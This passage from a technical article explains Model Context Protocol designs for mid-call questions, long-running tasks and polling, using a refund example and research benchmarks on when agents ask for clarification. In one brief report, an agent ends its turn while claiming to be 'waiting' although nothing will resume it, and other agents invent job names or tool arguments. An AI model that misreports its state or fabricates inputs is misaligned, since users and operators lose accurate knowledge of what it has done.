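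The name `refund_account` links the answer to the question, so a server can ask several questions at once and the client can return all the answers together. The retried call needs a new `id` because the protocol treats it as an independent request. `requestState` is text that only the server can interpret. The client must return it unchanged and must not try to read it.

A server can leave out `requestState` if the arguments and the answer are all it needs. The field is useful when the server asks a second question. Suppose the customer picks "other", and the server sends her to a web page where she can add an account. The next repeat of the call contains her response to the web page but not her earlier choice, so the server puts that choice in `requestState`. A server can also return `requestState` without a question. An overloaded machine can use this to send half-finished work to the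 client, which sends it back with the repeated call to whichever machine is free.

Roth and colleagues considered replacing the stream with a two-way connection, but rejected it because it would have required newer versions of HTTP and the server would still have depended on a long-lived connection. They also considered a special error for a client that returns too few answers. Since a client might not be able to recover from such an error, the server instead sends another request for the missing answers.

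Nothing in the protocol stops a server from asking forever. The Python and Ruby developer kits therefore give up after ten rounds by default.

### Why the server can't trust `requestState`

The server gives `requestState` to a client that someone else controls, and that person could change it. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes a tool that asks for confirmation before it deletes three files. Its state lists the files to delete and the current step. A malicious client replaces the three files in the state with a system file and changes the step from 1 to 2. The server then treats the deletion as confirmed and deletes the system file.

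For the refund, the state might contain this before the server protects it:

```json
{
  "step": "choose_account",
  "refundable": 400,
  "user": "customer-3107",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T14:10:00Z",
  "request": "digest of the tool name and arguments",
  "once": "9f2c71"
}
```

The server has looked up the order and found that $400 is refundable, and it saves the figure to avoid a second lookup. If it sent the figure to the client unprotected, a dishonest client could change 400 to 4000 and request ten times the refund. Many programs encode such data in Base64, which looks scrambled but can be decoded by anyone.

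The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, requires servers to treat `requestState` as though an attacker controlled it. If the state affects permissions, access to data or what the tool does, the server must also be able to detect changes. One method is to sign the state, which means computing a short code from the state and a secret key and attaching that code. When the state comes back, the server recomputes the code and rejects the state if the two codes don't match. A client without the key can't produce the right code for an altered state. Some methods also encrypt the state, which keeps the customer's details out of the client's logs.

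A signature shows that the server wrote the state, but not who is returning it, when, or with which call. The specification recommends three further checks:

| Protection | What it prevents in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Signature | A client raises the refundable amount from $400 to $4,000 |
| User binding | Another customer finds the state in a log and submits it under her own login |
| Expiry | Someone submits it next week, when the order or the account may have changed |
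| Request binding | A client attaches it to a refund for a different order or amount |

For request binding, the server stores a digest, a short code that changes if the tool's name or arguments change. An honest client repeats the call with the same arguments, so it passes the check.

The Python kit does much of this automatically. *Multi-round-trip requests*, the kit's documentation from Model Context Protocol, says that the standard server encrypts the state, ties it to the request and gives the user 600 seconds to answer each round. The server also ties the state to the user, but only if it has the user's identity. If a separate program in front of the server checks logins, the developer must supply an identity for this protection to work. The Ruby kit leaves the state unprotected unless the developer provides a key.

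Under this time limit, a customer who takes eleven minutes to find her account details gets an error, and the client has to restart the exchange. A one-day limit would give her enough time, but it would also give a thief a day to use a stolen state.

The Python kit's default key can bring back the problem the new design was meant to solve. Each process generates its own key when it starts, so one machine can't verify a state that another encrypted. With four machines and random distribution, about three quarters of legitimate retries would fail until the developer gave all four the same key. According to the documentation, mismatched keys are the most common cause of rejections, ahead of attacks.

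The kit also checks that the customer answered the exact question the server is now asking. If the developer rewords the question while she is deciding, the server asks again. A question that includes a live exchange rate can change on every repeat, in which case the server keeps treating her answer as out of date and asking again until the client reaches its limit of ten rounds.

### How a valid answer can pay twice

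All these checks can succeed twice for the same answer. Suppose the customer has picked A-2277 and the client repeats the call.

1. The server receives request 8, verifies the state and pays $400.
2. The connection breaks before the result reaches the client.
3. The client has no way to find out from the broken connection whether the payment went through. The protocol tells it to send the request again, so it sends request 9 with the same arguments, answer and `requestState`.
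4. The signature is valid, the user and arguments match, and the state is only four minutes old. A server that checks nothing else pays another $400.

The client may also close the stream itself. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) tells servers to treat a closed stream as a cancellation, but only recommends that they stop work as soon as practical. If the client closes the stream 30 seconds into a refund, the payment may already have gone out. The client should therefore treat the refund's outcome as unknown, and the agent shouldn't tell the customer that the refund failed.

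The specification warns that its recommended checks don't guarantee single use, and requires a server that needs single use to enforce it. For this the server needs a record that outlasts the request. Körbächer suggests putting a one-time number in the state, such as `once` in the example, and refusing to act on the same number twice. It is better for a refund tool to return the original result than to refuse, because the client still needs to find out what happened:

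```python
def pay_once(ref, account, amount):
    record = db.get_or_create(ref, account, amount)
    if record.result is None:
        record.result = bank.pay(record.account, record.amount, key=ref)
        db.save(record)
    return record.result
```

The database must allow only one record per reference, even if two requests arrive at the same moment. The bank must also recognise the reference. Otherwise the server could pay, crash before saving the result, and pay again on the next attempt.

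If the server checks the one-time number, it catches a client that sends the same answer again, but not one that starts over. If the state expires after the first payment, for example, the client makes a fresh call, and the server issues a new state with a new number. The server can catch this repeat too if it checks a reference in the tool's arguments, such as the case number C-8841, which stays the same in both calls. The support software should fill in the reference, because a model might invent a new one for its second attempt. The order number would be a poor choice, because the customer may be entitled to two separate refunds on one order.

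The new design therefore still needs a database for the refund, though not for the question. A payment provider already keeps records of payments, so this adds little work. A weather tool needs no such record because its lookups are idempotent.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published two months before the revision, warns that the protocol leaves idempotency to the underlying message format and to message queues, so responsibility falls on the client's side, where developers may overlook it. The message format, JSON-RPC, has no rule against carrying out an operation twice. A client can help by sending the same case number each time, but only the server or the bank can check whether the money has already been sent.

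The NSA also recommends signing messages, giving them expiry times and protecting against replay (sending a genuine message a second time). The July revision of the Model Context Protocol introduced similar measures for `requestState`. Its list of changes contains no general rule on repeated operations, so the NSA's warning still applies to tools that never ask a question.

### Comparing the two designs

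| | Call held open | Call ended and repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Server memory during the wait | A paused function and an open connection | None for the question, if the state travels in `requestState` |
| Connection drops while the customer decides | The server may lose the call | No effect, because no connection is open |
| Connection drops while the server pays | The client could resume some streams and collect the result | The client must repeat the call |
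| Server restarts during the wait | Its paused calls are lost | Another machine can continue if it has the key |
| Programming | The function continues where it paused | The function starts again from the top |
| Clients from before July 2026 | Work if they support elicitation | Need a translation layer and a session |

The new design handles a dropped connection much better than before during the wait, but arguably worse during the payment. Earlier versions of the protocol let a client reconnect to a stream and receive missed messages, if the server supported this. The July revision removed that option, so the client can now recover the result only by repeating the call.

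The client also becomes responsible for keeping the original arguments and the state until the customer answers. A client that saves both can restart and continue from where it was. If it saves nothing and crashes, the form disappears, and the server gets no answer and no explanation.

Programming is harder because each repeat runs the tool's function from its first line. Here is the earlier refund tool in the new style, again without the handling of refusals:

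```python
def issue_refund(call):
    check_order(call.order, call.amount)
    answer = call.answers.get("refund_account")
    if answer is None:
        return ask("refund_account", "Which account should receive your refund?")
    return pay_once(call.case, answer.account, call.amount)
```

The function now checks the order twice, which does no harm. But an email sent before the question would go out twice, like the voucher in the LangGraph example. A tool that asks four questions in a row needs code to work out which ones the customer has already answered. The Python kit can generate some of that code if the developer declares the questions in advance.

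Roth and colleagues admit that this way of programming is "less appealing". They considered supporting both styles and letting developers choose, but decided this would complicate the kits and make it harder to move a tool from one machine to many. Their argument is weaker for a server that only ever runs as a single program on the user's own computer, because it has no load balancer and its connection to the client is local. The C# kit still lets such servers wait in the old style, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)*.

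Support for older clients depends on the kit. The Ruby kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, describes a translation layer that is on by default. When a tool written in the new style requests input, the layer sends the request to an older client in the old way, collects the answer and runs the tool's function again. The developer writes the tool once, but the server needs a session with the older client, which brings back the problem of running the server on many machines.

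The C# kit makes the choice explicit for web servers. A server that runs without sessions can use the new design but can't send questions to older clients. A server that keeps sessions can send them questions but doesn't accept the new revision, so clients that support both versions have to fall back to the old one. A payment provider whose customers use both old and new clients might run two servers for a while.

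### What deployments could show

The published arguments for the change rely on reasoning about how web services work and on statements from companies. Supabase, which hosts databases, says in the July release announcement that it had long wanted to support elicitation but couldn't easily do so because its server runs without sessions. It now plans to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data. This is good evidence that the old design discouraged at least one company from asking users for input, but it doesn't show how well the new design works, because Supabase was describing a plan in launch publicity.

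The most useful measurement would be how long people take to answer. If nearly all of a provider's customers answer within 30 seconds and its server runs on one machine, holding the call open is simpler and has few drawbacks. Repeating the call makes more sense as waits get longer and the server runs on more machines. A provider could run the same refund tool both ways and count the calls it lost to dropped connections and restarts, the answers it rejected because the state had expired or the key was wrong, and the questions customers never answered.

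The comparison should cover the whole refund, from the first call to the final result. Körbächer notes that under the new design the customer's thinking time falls between two requests. The server's records may then show much faster responses even if the customer waits as long as before.

Duplicate payments would be harder to measure because they should be rare. If one repeated call in 10,000 led to a second payment, a provider would need to observe about 30,000 repeated calls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one duplicate. It would learn more quickly by deliberately breaking connections in a test system just after each payment is sent and counting how often a second payment follows.

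## Waiting for hours: tasks and polling

Suppose the payment provider requires one of its own specialists to review any refund that goes to an account other than the one that paid. The customer has chosen her business account, so her $400 refund goes into the specialist's queue, and he may take two hours to reach it. He works in the provider's software and never sees the support company's forms, so the client has no answer to attach when it repeats the call. A multi round-trip request therefore suits this wait badly, and the client needs another way to detect when he has decided.

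### One tool to submit, another to check

The homemade solution is a pair of tools. `submit_review` puts the case in the queue and returns a job number, and `check_review` takes that number and returns either "pending" or the decision. The model calls `submit_review` once, then calls `check_review` repeatedly until it gets a decision.

*Tasks*, a proposal for MCP (Bansal and Chang, 2025), describes what happened when teams at Amazon split slow tools in this way. One team had to debug a model that invented job names if it hadn't listed the real ones first. A research agent checked once, then ended its turn and claimed to be "waiting". Nothing runs between turns, so it couldn't resume until the user sent another message. In the refund case, the specialist's approval would go unread until the customer wrote again.

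A model that checks reliably is expensive, because each check is another step in the tool-calling loop and the runtime sends the whole conversation again. If the conversation starts at *H* tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and each check adds *g* more, then *n* checks send this many tokens:

*nH* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

An agent that checks every 5 seconds for two hours makes 1,440 checks. If the conversation starts at 20,000 tokens and each check adds 100, the agent processes about 132 million tokens, nearly 104 million of them from rereading the records of earlier checks. Caching makes repeated text cheaper, but cached text expires. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a tool description that advises an agent waiting for an eight-minute job to sleep for about 270 seconds twice, because sleeping for 60 seconds "burns the cache 8 times".

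*SentinelBench* (Kunzler Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of waiting on 100 tasks in imitation web applications, such as watching a jobs page and applying when a suitable role appears. One version of the agent could sleep for a chosen time and then check the page again. Another had a tool that watched the page and returned when a condition was met or the time ran out. On tasks stretched to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% of the tasks at a cost of $4.65 with the sleep tool, and 69% at a cost of $0.48 with the waiting tool. These agents were waiting for web pages, but a model that keeps checking for a person's answer would incur the same kind of cost.

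*The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) reports a small simulation in which the cost of waiting grew about 165-fold as the waits got longer if the model polled, but stayed flat if the agent ended its turn and another part of the system woke it later. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which builds that system, but they report that a plain program watching for the event was cheaper still. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes a similar fix for a coding agent, whose command tool now waits up to 180 seconds before returning control to the model.

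### Models have a poor sense of elapsed time

A model could save money by choosing sensible polling intervals, but it has no clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) notes that a model "observes tokens, not elapsed time". In the paper's tests, models did no better than chance at judging which of two tasks would take longer when the pairs were chosen so that apparent complexity was a poor guide to duration.

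Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models can tell when information has gone out of date. They built 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked up information on subjects from share prices to published regulations, and varied the time before the user's last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer from what it had or call a tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement and compared the choices of 18 models with the human judgements.

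The score averages how often a model made a new call when people wanted one and how often it made none when they didn't. Guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, and with a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65%. Timestamps led most models to call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a new call. They also made more calls in longer conversations, so they may have been using the number of turns to roughly estimate how much time had passed.

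A general reminder to consider elapsed time helped little. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models, while further training greatly improved small open models. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test concerns stale information, so it applies most clearly to what a model does when a run resumes after a long pause.

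*Learning to Wait* (2025) instead shows the agent how long it slept before earlier runs of the same command, so that it can choose its next wait. This may work for a software job that takes about the same time on each run. But a specialist who normally answers in 20 minutes may be on leave today, and the agent can't tell that from his past answers. Ordinary code can keep time exactly and check with almost no computation, so it makes sense to have code do the polling instead of the model.

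### The first version of MCP tasks

MCP did this in November 2025 with an experimental feature called tasks. A task is a stored record of unfinished work that a client can query until a result is ready. The client marked a tool call as a task, and the server returned an identifier immediately. The client then polled with the `tasks/get` method and collected the result with `tasks/result`. The model made one call and could receive one result, however many times the client polled.

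The design worked badly when the server needed an answer partway through. The task then moved to a state called `input_required`, and the client was supposed to call `tasks/result` early to give the server a stream for its question. But the Model Context Protocol required `tasks/result` to block until the whole task had finished. If the specialist asked for an invoice after ten minutes and decided after two hours, the client might hold a connection open for the remaining 110 minutes. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal for the redesign, calls this "a blocking trap".

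They also found the setup fragile. A client was allowed to request a task only from tools that accepted tasks, so it had to fetch the list of tools to learn which ones did. A third method, `tasks/list`, became unsafe on servers that couldn't identify their callers, because one client might see another's tasks.

### The July 2026 extension

The July 2026 revision removed tasks from the core protocol and made them an official extension, which clients and servers can choose to support. It has three methods:

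- `tasks/get` returns the task's current state, along with any open questions or the final result.
- `tasks/update` sends answers to those questions.
- `tasks/cancel` asks the server to stop.

The client now declares in each request that it can handle tasks, and the server decides whether to create one. If the server can't do the work without a task and the client hasn't declared support, the Model Context Protocol requires the server to return error -32021, "Missing Required Client Capability". A payment provider that wants to support older clients could return a case number and handle the review by email.

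A task is always in one of five states, and the last three in the table are final:

| State | Meaning | In the refund review |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | The work is in progress | The case is with the specialist |
| `input_required` | The server needs answers from the client | The specialist needs facts from the support company |
| `completed` | The call produced a result, which may be a tool error | The provider paid the refund, or the specialist rejected it |
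| `failed` | A protocol-level error stopped the call | The provider's server hit an internal error |
| `cancelled` | The task ended early at the client's request | The customer took store credit instead |

"Completed" therefore doesn't mean that anyone has paid the refund. The agent must read the result before it tells the customer anything.

### The specialist's review, step by step

At 09:00 the client calls `issue_refund` for the business account. The server stores a task, puts the case in the specialist's queue and replies:

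```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 11,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "6f1c0b7e-2d94-4c1a-9a55-e0b1d3c7f482",
    "status": "working",
    "statusMessage": "Waiting for a payments specialist",
    "createdAt": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 172800000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 5000
  }
}
```

`pollIntervalMs` sets the suggested polling interval to 5 seconds, and `ttlMs` sets the task's lifetime to 48 hours. The server must store the task before it sends this reply so that the client's first poll finds it. The client saves the identifier to disk and starts polling.

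At 09:20 the specialist needs two facts from the support company. The next poll returns them as questions, shortened here to leave out the forms and the fields that haven't changed:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "taskId": "6f1c0b7e-2d94-4c1a-9a55-e0b1d3c7f482",
  "status": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "invoice_name": { "method": "elicitation/create", "params": { } },
    "goods_returned": { "method": "elicitation/create", "params": { } }
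  }
}
```

Here "complete" means that the poll has finished, while `status` gives the state of the task. The client shows both questions to an employee. Until she answers, polling returns the same two questions 12 times a minute, so the client should use their keys to recognise them and avoid showing them again.

The rest of the review runs as follows.

1. At 09:25 the employee knows the name on the invoice but has to ask the warehouse about the goods. The client sends the first answer with `tasks/update`, under the key `invoice_name`. The server may accept this partial answer, and the task stays in `input_required`.
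2. At 09:30 the support software crashes. The task is on the provider's server, so it survives.
3. At 09:40 the software restarts, reads the saved identifier and polls again. Only `goods_returned` is still open. If the crash left the client unsure whether its first answer had arrived, it could send the answer again, because the server should ignore answers to questions that are already closed.
4. At 09:50 the employee confirms the return, and the task goes back to `working`.
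5. At 10:10 the specialist notices a typing error in the name and asks for it again. The server must use a new key, such as `invoice_name_2`. If it reused the old one, the client could mistake the question for one it had already answered and never show it.
6. At 11:00 the specialist approves the refund and the provider pays. The next poll returns `completed` with the result, which the runtime passes to the model.

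A crash right at the start would be harder to recover from. If the software crashed after the server created the task but before the software saved the task's identifier, it couldn't look the task up, because the July revision removed `tasks/list`. Calling the tool again could start a second review, unless the server uses the case number in the arguments to find and return the existing task.

When a client sends `tasks/cancel`, the server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the task. If the customer accepts store credit at 10:55 and the client tries to cancel the refund, the specialist may approve the payment at the same moment. The protocol lets the client stop tracking a task as soon as it has sent the cancel request, but for a refund, the client should keep polling until the task reaches a final state before issuing the credit.

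Tasks also bring back the need for shared storage or fixed routing when the provider's server runs on many machines. According to *Tasks*, the Model Context Protocol's documentation for the C# kit, if an answer reaches a machine other than the one running the tool, the developer must pass it on. The kit's built-in store keeps tasks in memory and is meant for development and tests, so a provider would have to supply a durable one.

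### How often to poll

In most reviews, the client has no more questions to relay after 09:50 and just waits for the specialist. In the simplest case, he asks nothing and decides after exactly two hours, or 7,200 seconds. Polling every 5 seconds then takes 7,200 / 5 = 1,440 polls.

Most of those polls are unnecessary, because a person who hasn't answered in the first hour is unlikely to answer in any particular 5 seconds. The client can instead double the interval after each poll, up to 300 seconds. The first six intervals are 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, which add up to 315. Another 23 intervals of 300 seconds bring the total to 7,215 seconds, so the client gets the answer on its 29th poll, 15 seconds after the person gives it. With other answer times, the delay could be as long as 5 minutes and would average about two and a half.

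A server could easily handle either number of polls for one refund. But with 1,000 reviews open at once, polling every 5 seconds produces 200 requests a second, compared with about 3 at the 300-second cap. The server can control this load because `pollIntervalMs` may change during a task and clients should respect it. It could suggest 5 seconds during an automatic check and 300 seconds once the case is queued for a person.

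A server can also notify the client when a task's state changes. The client opens a stream and lists the tasks to follow, and each notification contains the whole task, including any result.

| Method | Requests in two hours | Delay after the answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll every 5 seconds | 1,440 | Up to 5 seconds | Load on the server |
| Double the interval, up to 300 seconds | 29 | Up to 5 minutes | The customer may wait longer |
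| Notification | 1, plus a poll after each lost connection | Almost none | A stream has to stay open |

In the November 2025 version, clients were not allowed to rely on notifications. According to an overview of the current extension, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, clients can now use notifications instead of polling if the server supports them. But the protocol removed redelivery of missed messages in July, so a client whose connection breaks may miss the one notification it needs. It should poll once when it reconnects, and perhaps about every hour as a backup. The C# SDK doesn't support these notifications yet.

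### A task can expire before anyone answers

The examples in the extension's full specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, use lifetimes of one minute and one hour (60,000 and 3,600,000 milliseconds). If a developer copied either value into the refund tool, the task's lifetime would run out before a two-hour review finished. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) includes a demonstration in which tasks have a five-minute lifetime. That is long enough for the automatic report the demonstration generates, but it would also be too short for the specialist's review.

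Once the task's lifetime has passed, the server may mark it as failed and delete it. A client that polls after that gets error -32602, with a message such as "Task has expired". This error doesn't show whether the refund went through. The case may still be in the specialist's queue, and he could approve it an hour later. The agent should therefore look up the case by its number rather than tell the customer that the refund failed or start another one.

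A task's lifetime starts at its creation, so it includes time spent waiting for a person. Bansal and Chang originally proposed counting from the end of the work, which would protect slow reviews but keep abandoned ones in storage indefinitely. Under the current rule, the server should choose a lifetime longer than the reviewer's deadline, so that the client has time to collect the result. If specialists have 24 hours, a 48-hour lifetime gives a client that has been offline another day to do so. The server can also extend the lifetime later or set no limit.

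Software around the task may have its own limits. The C# kit's automatic polling stops if a task stays in `input_required` for 60 polls after the client has answered every question, which is five minutes at 5 seconds per poll. If the provider's server failed to return the task to `working` while the specialist read the employee's answers, the client would stop polling and try to cancel a review that was still in progress.

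### Working while the answer is pending

During the two-hour wait, an agent could draft the customer's confirmation, check whether the order included other faulty goods, or handle another customer's case. The November 2025 version of tasks let a server give the model a temporary result, such as "The review has started", so that the model could continue with something else.

The agent has to keep work that depends on the answer separate from work that doesn't. For example, it can prepare the confirmation but not send it. *AsyncTool* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents several tasks at once and delays their tool results, found that the delays clearly reduced performance. A developer can avoid much of this by starting a separate run for each customer. Each model then works on one case, and ordinary code checks which run is ready to continue.

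If the refund run has nothing else to do, the runtime can save a checkpoint and shut the run down until the answer arrives. Hunt and colleagues have the waiting agent write a short note to read when it resumes, which takes fewer tokens than rereading the full conversation. In their simulation, the note could replace the history only if it listed the facts the agent would need. For the refund, those include the case number, the amount, the chosen account and what the customer has been promised.

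The system that wakes the agent can fail too. Hunt and colleagues use a language model to match events with waiting agents. In their simulation, it woke no agents by mistake but missed 3.6% of the wake-ups it should have sent. At that rate, 36 of 1,000 refund runs would keep waiting after the specialist had decided. A timer that wakes every run after a day would resume them.

### When nobody answers

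The specialist may be ill, or the message may never have reached him. None of the five task states means "nobody answered", so the provider has to decide what happens then. It could use a schedule like this one:

| Time since the request | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Notifies the specialist and shows him the deadline |
| 2 hours | Sends one reminder |
| 4 hours | Offers the case to a second specialist |
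| 24 hours | Closes the review without paying, and returns the case to the support company |

The second specialist helps more than extra reminders, since a reminder can't reach someone who is away. If each specialist has an 80% chance of answering in time and their absences are unrelated, adding the second cuts the chance of getting no answer in time from 20% to 4%. The gain is smaller if both have the same day off. When one specialist decides, the software should close the case for the other. If they disagree, it should stop any payment that hasn't gone out.

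At the deadline, the server should return a completed result such as "Not reviewed within 24 hours, no refund issued". If it returned a refusal, the agent might wrongly tell the customer that someone had judged her claim and rejected it. With the completed result, the agent can apologise for the delay and pass the case to an employee.

An answer can also arrive after the deadline. Suppose the specialist returns on the third day and approves the refund, but an employee has already given the customer store credit. The server should ignore the approval, because a task in a final state can't change. It should also show the specialist that the case has closed, or he will believe he has authorised a payment. If the customer still wants a refund, the support software can open a new review using current records.

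When an answer arrives just before the deadline, the order and the account still need the usual recheck. The refund tool's code should do this, because the results of Cheng and colleagues give little reason to expect the model to notice what has changed in 23 hours.

### Why silence should not count as consent

A company that pays when the deadline passes, assuming that a specialist who objected would have replied, doesn't know whether he would approve. He may not have seen the request, or he may still be looking into it.

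The costs are also unequal. Let *p* be the chance that an unreviewed refund is wrong, *L* the loss from paying a wrong one, and *D* the cost of delaying a correct one. Paying on silence is the cheaper policy only if *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means:

*p* < *D* / (*L* + *D*)

If a wrong payment loses $400 and a delay costs $5 in extra work and goodwill, *p* has to be below about 1.2%. Refunds still awaiting an answer are probably riskier than average, because reviewers tend to deal with the clear cases first.

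Treating silence as consent also means that requests get approved when the notification system breaks. If the specialists' inbox failed on a Friday evening with 200 refunds of $400 waiting, the company would pay out $80,000 over the weekend without review. A dishonest customer could also avoid review by sending her claim just before a public holiday.

Waiting is sometimes more dangerous than acting. If an agent detects that someone is emptying a customer's account but takes no action until a specialist replies, the customer could lose all her money. The safe default in that case is a reversible step, such as freezing the account for a few hours.

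A company can still decide that refunds under $50 go out after 24 hours if nobody objects. The manager who set this rule gives the permission, knowing that the company might lose up to $50 on each mistake. The record should name her and the rule instead of listing the specialist as having approved the refund.

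## Whether models know when to ask

Even a prompt answer takes some of a person's time, so an agent should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth that time. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described how a program could make this comparison. Its example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or filled in an appointment for her to check.

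### The rule for asking

Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value and weights it by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user has a certain goal, then acting on it without asking has the expected value:

*p* × (value of acting when she has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when she doesn't)

The program calculates the values of asking and of doing nothing with formulas of the same form, then picks the option with the highest value. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but if the user wants the action, it is better to act without asking first. The program therefore does nothing when *p* is low, asks when it is in the middle and acts when it is high.

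The refund agent has to choose an account, so its options are to guess or to ask. Let *p* be the chance that its guess is right, *L* the loss if the money goes to the wrong account, *c* the cost of asking, including the delay, and *e* the chance that the answer is wrong. If we count a correct payment without a question as free, guessing costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average and asking costs *c* + *eL*. The agent should ask when:

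(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *eL*

Suppose an agent's guess is right 90% of the time, a wrong payment loses $400 and a question costs $15. Guessing then costs $40 on average. If answers are always right, asking costs $15, so the agent should ask. If 7% of answers are wrong, asking costs $15 + $28 = $43 on average, so the agent should guess. Asking is cheaper only when fewer than 6.25% of answers are wrong. For a $90 refund, guessing costs $9 on average, so even a reliable answer isn't worth $15.

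The rule treats every wrong payment as equally costly and every question as equally harmful. In practice, the tenth question of the day may do more harm than the first, because it makes people careless about later ones. The harm also depends on timing. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long message, because its users preferred to finish reading first.

The rule also assumes that the agent always follows the customer's answer, which wastes the information in the agent's own guess. Suppose there are two possible accounts and the agent and the customer make mistakes independently. The agent passes the case to an employee when they disagree. With the figures above, they disagree in 15.6% of cases and agree on the wrong account in only 0.7%. If the employee costs $20 for each case passed on and always finds the right account, the whole procedure costs about $21 on average. Asking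 is then worth the cost, even though 7% of the customer's answers are wrong.

The hardest assumption to meet is that *p* is accurate. If the agent estimates 90% but is right only 70% of the time, guessing costs $120 instead of $40. LookOut got its estimate from a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages and kept learning from its user's behaviour. A language model can output a confidence estimate, but nothing in the tool-calling loop requires it to produce one or compare it with the possible loss. The rule is also limited to questions of fact, because an estimate can't replace a supervisor's permission.

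### Tasks with missing details

Researchers test whether models ask at the right time by removing details from tasks and giving the agent a way to get them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, half in programming and half in writing database queries, with an average of nearly four gaps each. Some gaps are missing values, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. Others are requests with several possible meanings, or instructions that contradict each other.

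The agent could ask questions by calling a tool named `ask_human`, which a Llama model answered in place of a person. The Llama model compared each question with a list of the gaps and returned the stored answer if the question targeted one of them, or "irrelevant question" if it didn't. The researchers kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without the tool, so lucky guesses hardly affect the results. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

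| Model | Passed with all details given | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps left unresolved | Questions that hit no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 4% | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 9% | 75% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 20% | 52% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 24% | 51% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not reported | 27% | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 29% | 47% | 47% |

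The low pass rates partly reflect the scoring, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an 84% chance of resolving each of four gaps would pass only about half the time in a single attempt. The tool was also stricter than a colleague would be. It rejected broad questions and answered only one part of a question that covered two gaps, so the last column probably overstates how many questions were useless.

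Models are also changing quickly. GPT-5.4 passed 1% of the programming tasks, and its successor, GPT-5.5, passed 32%. Companies have since released newer models.

Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had the task description alone. This matters for the design of question tools, because an agent that has to ask all its questions before it starts would miss most of the gaps.

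Every task in HiL-Bench calls for at least one question. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks that call for none. It took 500 real bug reports, had GPT-4o write a shortened version of each, and gave agents either the full or the short version. GPT-4o also played the user and answered only from the full report.

When the researchers required agents to ask, all six models fixed significantly more of the bugs with shortened reports, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Without that requirement, the models almost never asked. Some of them may have seen these bugs in training, which would make missing details look less harmful than they are. Trinh and colleagues chose a different set of programming tasks for this reason.

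Vague wording can do more harm than leaving something out. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, found that references such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while removing the detail entirely could make the gap easier to recognise. By the same logic, a customer who writes "refund it to my account" may be at more risk of a wrong guess than one who doesn't mention an account. GPT-5.2 used the question tool in 97% of its trials, and having the tool raised the share of tasks it completed by 32 percentage points. Every task lacked something, so the 97% doesn't show that the model can tell when a question is needed.

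Other benchmarks mostly suggest that models ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs cases in which an agent should ask with similar ones in which it should act. Its review of earlier work describes a test in which all ten models tended to ask too little, and this tendency grew as conversations got longer. In another test, agents tended to invent missing arguments for tool calls.

### Asking about the wrong things

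Recent models ask more often, but many of their questions are unnecessary. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions agents asked across all models and tasks, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to the task's requirements.

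The agents did better at following stated preferences. On tasks that required an action, they asked in 78% of trials when the user wanted to review first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

A question about missing information is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents focus on such questions. Its 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, include hidden facts that change the best plan and similarly worded ones that don't. Agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, which is only slightly better than if they had asked indiscriminately.

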